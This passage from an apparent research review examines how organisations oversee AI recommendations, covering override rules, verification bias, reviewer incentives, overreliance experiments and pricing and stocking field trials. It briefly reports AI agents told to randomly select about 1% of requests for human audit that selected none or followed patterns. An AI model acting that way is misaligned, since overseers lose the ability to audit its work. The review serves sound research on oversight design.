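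D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no repayment record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. The following table applies this to a lender whose officers may override the AI in either direction.

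| AI recommends | Officer decides | Does the lender see repayment? | What randomly chosen test loans would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes | Little that is new |
| Deny | Approve | Yes | Little that is new |
| Approve | Deny | No | How many good borrowers the officers' overrides turned away |
| Deny | Deny | No | How many good borrowers the AI and the officers both turned away |

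Which outcomes the lender sees depends on which recommendations officers may override. If they may override approvals but not denials, which may seem the cautious choice, the lender never learns whether applicants the AI denied would have repaid. If they may override only denials, the lender sees how every AI approval turns out, along with the denials that officers chose to reverse. The Chinese lender has a good deal of evidence about denials because its officers approved so many loans that the AI recommended denying. The denials they accepted could still include many good borrowers.

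A lender can test directly whether denied applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose the AI and the officers agree to deny 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the lender makes loans to 20 of the 400, chosen at random. If 15 repay, the best estimate is that about 300 of the 400 would have repaid. With so few loans, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths, so the lender would need to make more test loans before changing its policy. It also has to accept the defaults, which makes this method easier to justify for small loans than for large ones. The random draw should take place outside the AI. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that agents told to pick about 1% of requests at random for human audit picked none or followed patterns in the request numbers.

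A randomised trial can answer part of the question without lending to applicants the officers reject. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which chance decides whether an officer sees the AI's advice, so the two groups of applicants contain, on average, the same number of people who would repay. If the officers with advice approve 30 more good borrowers per 1,000 applications, they must have turned away 30 fewer good borrowers, even though nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. The trial therefore shows how much the advice improves the officers' decisions.

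The method cannot show exactly how well the AI would do alone. For applicants whom the AI would approve but the officers denied, an analyst can only calculate the result if all of them defaulted and the result if all repaid. The range between these results widens as the number of such applicants grows. The method also assumes that an applicant's repayment depends on whether the lender makes the loan, not on how it reached the decision. That assumption would be doubtful at the Chinese lender, where officers also changed the loan terms.

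Missing outcomes limit learning wherever it takes place. A retrained model, an experienced officer and a supplier that collects its customers' corrections may all learn from the same incomplete record. An override rule therefore affects what an organisation can learn, even if the lessons are held in a model or in people's memories. This is a weaker claim than saying that learning takes place mainly in routines, but it is much safer.

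### A supervisor who never finds out

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) prove in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that a careful supervisor may never discover whether a machine is any good, however many cases they see. In their model, a doctor and a machine each assess whether a patient needs a biopsy, and the doctor does not know whether the machine is better or worse than they are. The doctor weighs the two assessments according to how likely it seems that the machine is better, and performs a biopsy if disease then seems likely enough. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient has the disease, so the doctor's opinion of the machine changes only after a biopsy, which creates verification bias.

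The evidence a doctor sees depends on whether the doctor already trusts the machine. A doctor who distrusts it biopsies the patients who look suspicious to the doctor. Each result tests the machine's judgement, whether or not it flagged the patient, so the doctor's view of the machine becomes more accurate. A doctor who trusts the machine biopsies only the patients it flags, and so sees all of its false alarms and none of the cases it misses.

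Suppose a doctor is unsure which of two types of machine they have. The better type flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, the worse type flags 80% and 20%, and the doctor's own accuracy lies between the two. The machine is in fact the better type, the doctor follows it, and 5% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 45 correctly and raises 95 false alarms. Each correct flag raises the odds that the machine is the better type by an eighth, and each false alarm halves them. The doctor loses confidence and returns to their own judgement, sees the machine do well on those patients, begins to trust it again, and then sees the same run of false alarms. With these accuracy rates, the doctor keeps switching between the machine and their own judgement forever if fewer than about 40% of patients have the disease.

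The opposite mistake can happen when most cases do need action. If 70% of patients need a risky operation, for example, the worse machine would correctly flag 560 patients in 1,000, raise 60 false alarms and miss 140 who needed it. A surgeon who follows the machine never learns about the 140, and sees far more correct flags than false alarms. The surgeon may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one.

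Both results depend on the supervisor learning nothing from cases without a verified outcome. In the biopsy example, the better machine leaves 860 of 1,000 patients unflagged, whereas the worse one would leave 770. A doctor who counted the unflagged patients would have evidence that the machine is the better one, and here that evidence would more than offset the false alarms. Hospitals may lack the good estimates this calculation needs of how common the disease is and how accurate each type of machine would be. Even so, recording the machine's negative outputs takes little effort, and an organisation that keeps only the cases it acted on loses this evidence.

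Random tests would help here too. A hospital can have a second specialist read a random sample of unflagged scans, or check those patients' records a year later, but it can't biopsy people with no sign of disease just to test its software.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) emphasises that systematic overriding need not come from algorithm aversion, an inherent mistrust of machines. In the model, a doctor who keeps overriding a good system may be responding sensibly to the results that the hospital's procedure makes visible, and telling the doctor to trust the system more would not change that procedure.

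### Paying people to check a machine that is nearly always right

The doctor in that model always looks at the case carefully, but an employee may not, especially if the AI is usually right. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an organisation must pay more to keep people vigilant as the AI becomes more reliable.

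The reason is that a reviewer's effort matters only when the AI is wrong. Suppose careful checking catches half the errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at $10 a case. The employer cannot observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for every correct final output. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, checking raises the chance of the bonus by only one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $1,000 to justify the effort. Since 99% of the final outputs are then correct, the employer pays about $990 a case to prevent losses that average $50 in the insurer's example. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the bonus has to be $10,000.

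Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Under a simple bonus like this one, the necessary payment grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because a lazy reviewer who accepts everything will usually pass them. A prize for high accuracy over many cases does not solve it either, and neither does a bonus for agreeing with other reviewers. More complicated schemes may slow the growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the necessary payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

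The proof assumes that pay for a task can't be negative. An employer that could fine reviewers heavily for missed errors could motivate them with much lower average pay, but few people would accept such a contract. The model also assumes that reviewers have no professional pride and no concern for the people an error would hurt. Some reviewers certainly have both, although the Wharton summary argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

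An employer facing this problem may rationally delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others would be a better option, because people would know where to look for errors. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that making inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. In the example above, a tool that halved the effort of checking would halve the bonus.

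Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of cases where it knows the right answer, and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of cases contain planted errors and careful checking catches half of them, a $400 bonus is enough to justify $10 of effort per case, and it costs the employer only about $10 a case on average. The employer no longer needs to know the AI's own error rate to set the bonus. It also gets a direct estimate of the catch rate, which is an input to the review-value formula.

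Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Invented errors are easy to produce but may look artificial. Past mistakes by the same AI look natural, but there may be few of them, and a new model may make different ones. The employer must also make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

Experimental evidence suggests that better incentives also have drawbacks. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the situation improved the performance of people working with an AI, but they also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

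*The Institutional Window* (2026) models a similar problem with skill, in which people learn from AI failures on the cases they work through themselves and lose skill on the cases they leave to the AI. If people gain as much skill from one failure as they lose from one case left to the AI, they must work through about 91% of cases to maintain their skill when the AI fails in 10% of them, and 98% when it fails in 2%. The shares are this high because, in this version of the model, people learn nothing from working through a case that the AI also gets right. The required share still rises with the AI's reliability if people learn a little from such cases, but it would presumably be much lower if they learned almost as much from them as from failures.

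### When a better model lowers output

Reviewers may also put in less effort because they overestimate the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that when this happens, replacing a model with a better one can reduce what people and the AI achieve together.

In one model, a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among projects. Each project takes time to set up, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time checking and correcting the result. More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who judges the AI accurately will check less as it improves, complete more projects and get more successes in total.

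Suppose the worker knows a new model is larger or more advanced but overestimates how much this helps with the task. The table gives a worked example of Qi and Wang's equations for a worker who has 100 hours, spends one hour setting up each project and overestimates the AI's effective capability by a factor of three.

| AI's success rate without checking | Success rate the overrating worker expects | Successes if the worker judges accurately | Successes if the worker overrates the AI |
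|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 0% | 32 | 32 |
| 7% | 21% | 33 | 32 |
| 21% | 50% | 36 | 21 |
| 50% | 88% | 50 | 50 |

In the third row, the worker who overrates the AI believes that checking is no longer worth the time and starts 100 projects, of which 79 fail and 21 succeed. Someone working without AI would have had 32 successes. In the last row, the AI is good enough that moving straight to the next project really is the best use of the worker's time, so the mistaken belief does no harm.

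A better model reduces output only if workers overrate the AI by more than a certain amount. A worker who underrates the AI spends too long on each project and gains less from an improvement than a worker who rates it accurately, but the improvement never reduces total output. Managers introducing a new model therefore have a reason to worry more about workers overrating it than underrating it.

In Qi and Wang's model, the employer pays each time a worker uses the AI, while the worker cares only about the number of successes. Even a worker who rates the AI accurately therefore checks less than the employer would like. Overrating the AI widens this gap, while slight underrating may increase profit, so correcting workers' beliefs is especially useful when they overrate it. Charging workers for part of the AI's cost can encourage more careful checking, but as the AI gets more expensive, the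 employer has to bear more of the cost or workers will stop using it.

The paradox depends on the worker keeping the false belief despite experience. In the third row, the worker expects half the projects to succeed but only about a fifth do, a gap the worker should notice if failures come to light quickly. Qi and Wang reply that people use the same model on very different tasks, that new models arrive before people have understood the old ones, and that verification bias hides some of the evidence. Their argument is stronger for work such as legal research or software design, where a mistake may stay hidden for months, than for code that automated tests can check within minutes.

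More AI assistance can reduce productivity for reasons other than overrating. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find that this can happen when the assistance affects how people develop skill, or when the AI's unreliability varies within the model.

### Adjusting authority and adjusting the model

An organisation that can learn how good its AI is still has to decide what to change. It can leave the AI as it is and alter how much authority it has. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats this authority as a weight between 0 and 1:

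final recommendation = weight × AI's recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation

The reference comes from a process the organisation has already validated. If an AI suggests a credit limit of $20,000, the reference is $12,000 and the weight on the AI's suggestion is 0.25, the customer's limit is $14,000. The organisation revises the weight by Bayesian updating, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence according to the rules of probability. The weight depends on the AI's past reliability and the risk involved. Under the policy, the organisation records the AI's reported confidence separately and does not treat it as proof that the AI deserves trust.

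Dixon tested the adaptive policy against five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that moved its recommendation quickly towards the reference did best. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but the tests favoured it by scoring every policy on the governance objective it was built to maximise. Dixon describes its investment performance in a replay of historical market data only as competitive. A weighted average makes sense for a credit limit or an investment, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to perform a biopsy.

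The other choice is to adjust the AI. Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues examined this in agent-based simulations, in which many simulated people and machine-learning systems follow programmed rules and learn over time. Human adjustments to the systems were largely beneficial, but under certain conditions they helped less and could even do harm. Relying on knowledge that the systems had created could help an organisation learn in a turbulent environment, but only if it invested heavily in setting them up and coordinated them well with people. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, also concludes that this coordination should take the organisation's environment into account.

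A plausible explanation is that an adjustment transfers people's beliefs into the system, whether or not they are right. If loan officers notice that a local factory is about to close, they can adjust the credit model without waiting for it to learn from a wave of defaults. But if their beliefs still reflect the previous recession when the model has already detected a recovery, their adjustment removes something the organisation had learned. Override logs could help distinguish these situations, provided someone checks how the overrides turned out before using them as corrections. The simulations cannot show how often real adjustments help, because their results depend on the rules the researchers programmed.

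Sturm also reports a study of a real group of traders who worked with a machine-learning system. The traders and the system learned from each other, and together they traded better than either did alone. Trading suits this kind of learning unusually well, as it suited Dixon's replay, because market prices later show what a rejected recommendation would have earned. A lender or hospital that wanted to revise its AI's authority in the same way would first have to produce some of that evidence with test cases.

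## Experiments on how people read AI outputs

A good interpretation rule leads people to accept an AI's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. The formal models mostly assumed some level of this skill. Experiments can measure it because the researcher knows the right answers and can choose which outputs will be wrong.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

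Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and a person accepts or reverses each answer. Then

share of correct final answers = (AI's accuracy × share of right answers accepted) + (AI's error rate × share of wrong answers reversed)

If an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 95% of its right answers and reverses 25% of its wrong ones, 81% of the final answers are correct. If a warning raises both reversal rates by ten percentage points, that share falls to 75%, because most of the extra reversals are of right answers. If a rule instead helped the person reverse 45% of the wrong answers and still only 5% of the right ones, the share would rise to 85%.

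An AI with 80% accuracy gives four right answers for every wrong one. To improve on that accuracy, a person reviewing its answers has to be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% accuracy, they have to be more than nineteen times as likely.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread within the groups, corrected for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The combination did better than both when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, letting people make the final choice usually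 made results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54).

In one set of experiments in the review, people working with an AI did better than either alone at one task, but worse than the AI alone at another. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

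Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and code 420 papers on generative AI, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. It found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error for the old and new losses overlap, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. But better models have not removed the loss, at least in the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

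The newer review adds one finding, that human-AI combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review could barely test this link because only three of its experiments had fixed such a division in advance. The newer analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from asking a person to redo the AI's whole decision, which is something to address in the delegation rule.

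### What people do with wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions of a kind that invites a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

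Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Those with access were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those working alone.

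The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Averaged over both kinds of question, people with access scored about 51%, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants had no reason to suspect sabotage, so trusting the chatbot was fairly sensible. The extra confidence is harder to defend, because it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more faulty answers.

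In another experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In the last experiment, with 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of its right ones. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is much more useful than general distrust. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more. An employer can easily pay a similar bonus, but can't give immediate feedback when outcomes are known late or, as with refused loans, never.

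In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. They chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, which were equally accurate and almost identical. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Participants received no feedback.

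Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so for 63% of the predictions. Their predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not adjust anything. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations in the least accurate quarter and 64% of the rest. When they did adjust, they also made smaller changes to the least accurate recommendations, moving them by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

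The gap of four points is small. The more important finding is that large errors did not attract more attention, probably because participants saw only the same pupil profiles as the model. A statistical model makes its largest errors on pupils whose results don't match their profiles, so participants had little chance of recognising these cases. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that expertise and access to information could change the result. The right to adjust the model's predictions did make people more willing to use it. They chose the model 66% of the time without that right and about 73% with it. An organisation could therefore be pleased that staff readily accept a new system even as their corrections make its results slightly worse.

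### Showing confidence

Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), points out that AI output sounds confident and shows few signs of doubt. An obvious remedy is to display the AI's uncertainty. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online participants eight claims to fact-check. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents, and participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below.

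The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. The percentage therefore carried no information about who was right, yet it shifted people's choices by 16 points. People evidently respond to a confidence figure even when it is uninformative. An organisation should check such figures against outcomes before displaying them. The AI should turn out to be right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence.

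Even an accurate confidence figure may not improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Passing only the uncertain cases to people may therefore save time, but it improves those decisions only if reviewers have information that the AI lacks or notice something it misses. Hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate, much like the general warning in the arithmetic above.

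### When two good models disagree

A confidence figure may not show that another, equally good model would have scored the same person differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of uncertainty affects real decisions. Admissions officers at a highly selective US university saw a single score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score came from one of two models, chosen at random, and the officers were not shown the uncertainty.

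The researchers built both models with the same method and the same kinds of data, but trained one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 regular admissions round. If one model gave an applicant a 7 and the other gave a 5, the officer was equally likely to see either score. The officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

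Among the 14,305 applicants who received different scores from the models, the university admitted about 4.4% when the higher score was displayed and 4.0% when the lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, and there was no clear effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

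The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. But places were so few that one point would be about a quarter of these applicants' chance of admission, so it is fair to report "little evidence of an effect" but too strong to report "no effect". Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers mostly ignored the score or used it while allowing for small errors. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, with no cut-off, and officers could also read essays and recommendation letters. Any of these conditions might explain the result, but the experiment did not vary them.

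A high rate of agreement between staff and an AI doesn't show that the AI is making the decisions. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, so someone who looked only at the admission records would have concluded that officers were following it. But the models and the officers were probably responding to the same strengths in the applications.

### Explanations, and something to check them against

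Warren and colleagues also varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read what made it more or less certain, and a third got only the verdict and percentage restated in words. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But people who got an explanation opened all the evidence less often, 55% and 57% of the time in the two groups, compared with 83% without one. Many apparently accepted the explanation as a summary and read less.

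All three groups distinguished correct AI verdicts from incorrect ones fairly well, using 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. The evidence itself seems to have helped most. In earlier studies that put sources behind links, only 10–28% of people clicked on them. Here the two documents for each claim opened in the same window, and 64% of participants read both for every claim. During a pilot, people read the evidence so closely that they neglected the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict.

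The table shows the earlier calculation for these results and for Shaw and Nave's. The last column gives the AI accuracy above which accepting every answer would do better.

| Experiment | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Accepting everything is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| Shaw and Nave, last experiment, control group | 12% | 20% | 62% |
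| Shaw and Nave, last experiment, bonus and feedback | 8% | 42% | 84% |
| Warren and colleagues, all groups | 27% | 64% | 71% |

The thresholds favour people because they count every rejection of a wrong answer as a correction, although in the fact-checking task a rejection only led to more research. Even so, an AI that is right 90% of the time would have done better alone in every row. The fact-checkers caught the most errors, but they also sent a quarter of the correct verdicts back for more work. The extra work may be acceptable for a newspaper but take too long for a call centre.

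A study summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Consistent with this, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between one's own answer and the AI's by 12% in a question-answering task. The two meta-analyses also differ on explanations. The 2024 review found no significant effect, while the 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, though not to outperforming the better of the person and the AI. This may be because generative AI's explanations are easier to check, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. For a credit report, the safest lesson is to place the relevant bank statement next to the AI's claim about it, since an extra paragraph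 defending the claim may discourage the officer from checking.

### Judging first

An organisation can also require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which this requirement reduced overreliance, although people preferred and trusted designs without it.

Many systems instead show people the AI's output before they have recorded their own judgement. In Catalonia, prison staff see a tool's estimate of the risk that an inmate will reoffend, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with the tool 96.8% of the time. The paper suggests that this arrangement favours compliance because staff never state a judgement of their own. Agreement could also have other causes, as the admissions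 records show, but nobody can tell which apply without a record of what staff thought before they saw the estimate.

The disadvantage of having people answer before they see the AI's prediction is that they also hold on to wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved puzzles this way. When their answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 42%, after adjusting for which answer was correct. The sample is small, but the effect is what one would expect from people who have just committed to an answer.

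Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's should therefore help most when people are at least as good as the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, the AI was better: alone, it scored 87% on diagnostic cases, while clinicians without it scored 75%. Clinicians who consulted the AI after forming their own opinion scored 82%, and those who saw its opinion first scored 85%. That three-point difference could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine points.

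Recording first answers has a benefit that these scores leave out, though, because it lets an organisation see how well staff do unaided and how often the AI changes their minds for the better. An organisation that needs this information could require a first judgement on a random tenth of cases and avoid slowing down the rest.

### Requiring a reason

Many override rules require a written reason, but direct experiments on this requirement are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-welfare hotline, as described by Lee and colleagues. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a risk score, but were still less likely to follow scores that the system had miscalculated. An obstacle to overriding therefore need not prevent good overrides, but the study had no comparison group that could override without approval, so it cannot show how many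 good overrides the requirement prevented.

In theory, the effect of requiring written reasons depends on who has to give them. If only staff who override the AI must give a reason, overriding takes more effort than accepting. As in the model of rationed overrides, staff should then skip the overrides with the smallest expected benefit. Some of those would have been mistakes, but a tired officer may also skip good ones. Requiring a reason for acceptance as well would remove the imbalance, but staff would have to fill in a form for every case and would be tempted to paste in the AI's own explanation.

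Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender to an AI will write shorter justifications. If so, the length of comments could be a simple warning sign, at least until staff learn that someone is measuring it. Their experiments recorded answers and confidence, not justifications, so the prediction is untested. A straightforward test would randomly vary whether staff must give reasons for every decision, only for overrides or not at all, and compare how often they followed right and wrong outputs.

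### From a half-hour test to years of work

Short experiments are a good way to show that a particular display changes what people do, because everything else stays the same. They are less informative about how large the change would be at work. The median participant in *Learning to Trust* (2026), which studied whether people can learn to read an AI's confidence signals, finished in about nine minutes. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Of the 88 that described the pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment, so careless answers did not reduce what participants earned. A larger sample, such as the 1,053 paid participants in a test of approval prompts, does not solve this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

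*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though much less than inexperienced ones. The 27 participants rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

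Other results are more encouraging. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI rather than a colleague. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that algorithmic risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts, and that override rates are high.

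A plausible reason for the difference is that judges and admissions officers know things about a case that the score leaves out, while a radiologist works from the same image as the AI, and the students in Zurich had the same nine facts as the model. If so, an interpretation rule should focus on giving reviewers information the AI did not have. However, there is limited evidence on whether judges' overrides improve decisions.

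Experiments also contain far more errors than most jobs. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and 95 of the 220 women in the second-reader study had cancer, compared with about 0.6% in ordinary screening. If rare errors make vigilance harder to sustain, as the formal models suggest, short tests may underestimate complacency, though their low stakes may exaggerate carelessness. The experiments also leave out colleagues who answer questions, managers who count overrides, and newcomers who copy the team, and participants don't pass on what they learn in half an hour.

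The admissions experiment avoided some of these problems by randomising within ordinary work. A lender could do the same by randomly choosing applications for which its reports would show the confidence figure or ask officers for a first judgement. If the lender ran the experiment for two years, it could compare the effect in the first month with that in the last, after the novelty had worn off and some of the original officers had left.

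## Field experiments on delegation and discretion

In a field experiment, an organisation changes a rule for a random selection of stores, products, patients or workers and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the stakes are real, the comparison can show whether the organisation ends up better off, which half-hour tests cannot. It is harder to tell why, because a new rule usually changes several things at once. Companies also refuse to randomise anything they consider too risky, which has shaped the evidence on who should decide.

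### Retailers that overruled their managers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American car parts retailer whose buyers choose the stock for its stores. Choosing stock is difficult because a car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car won't start will go elsewhere rather than wait for an order. The retailer had built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged weak products for removal. Buyers could keep a flagged product, and did so more than half the time.

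To test this right to override, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others for 12 months, across more than 30,000 products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For new products whose sales were still growing, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most of the products were at the mature or declining stage.

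A new part has almost no sales history for the tool to learn from, but buyers could get information from suppliers. Owners of cars under warranty take them to dealers, who get replacement parts directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers find out early which parts are selling. The researchers' interviews suggested that buyers and suppliers exchange this kind of information constantly. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the retailer's own records probably contain most of what a supplier could add. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found something similar using records from another large retailer rather than an experiment. Managers could improve forecasts by overriding them when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did harm when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders or had poor incentives.

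The obvious override rule for the parts retailer would be to follow buyers' decisions on growing products and the tool's recommendations on the rest. The experiment did not test that rule, and buyers might respond by arguing that more of their products were still growing. George Mason University suggests instead that buyers choose what the company stocks and the algorithm decides which stores get it.

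Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set most of its prices. Each week, the algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit for a given revenue target. It must follow rules, such as a limit on how far a price can move in a week. Category managers, who specialise in a group of products such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. Pricing managers approve these overrides in batches that may contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discount suits each country. Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

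*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked a random selection of overrides without telling the category managers. The smaller experiment, on about 33,000 products in 12 countries, limited the risk by covering only the half of overrides that looked worst. The researchers ranked overrides by comparing the algorithm's profit margin forecast at the manager's price with its forecast at its own price. The larger experiment, on some 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked overrides of any rank. The table shows the effect of blocking on the products whose prices managers wanted to change.

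| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment (15 days): lower-ranked half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment (13 days): all | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Larger experiment: lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Larger experiment: higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% gain is less impressive than it looks because it is measured against a small base. At the managers' prices, one half of the products in that experiment would together have made a loss. The lower-ranked overrides in the larger experiment should have been similar to those blocked in the smaller one, yet blocking them brought no clear gain. One difference is that the managers' discounts were smaller in the larger experiment, where blocking them raised prices by about 15%, compared with roughly a third in the smaller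 one. The evidence that good overrides earn money is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much bad ones lose.

A likely cause of the bad overrides is that category managers set the same discount for a product in every country where Zalando sells it. A coat might need a large discount in one country and none in another, but a manager whose category contains tens of thousands of products has no time to set each price separately. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices did vary more between countries.

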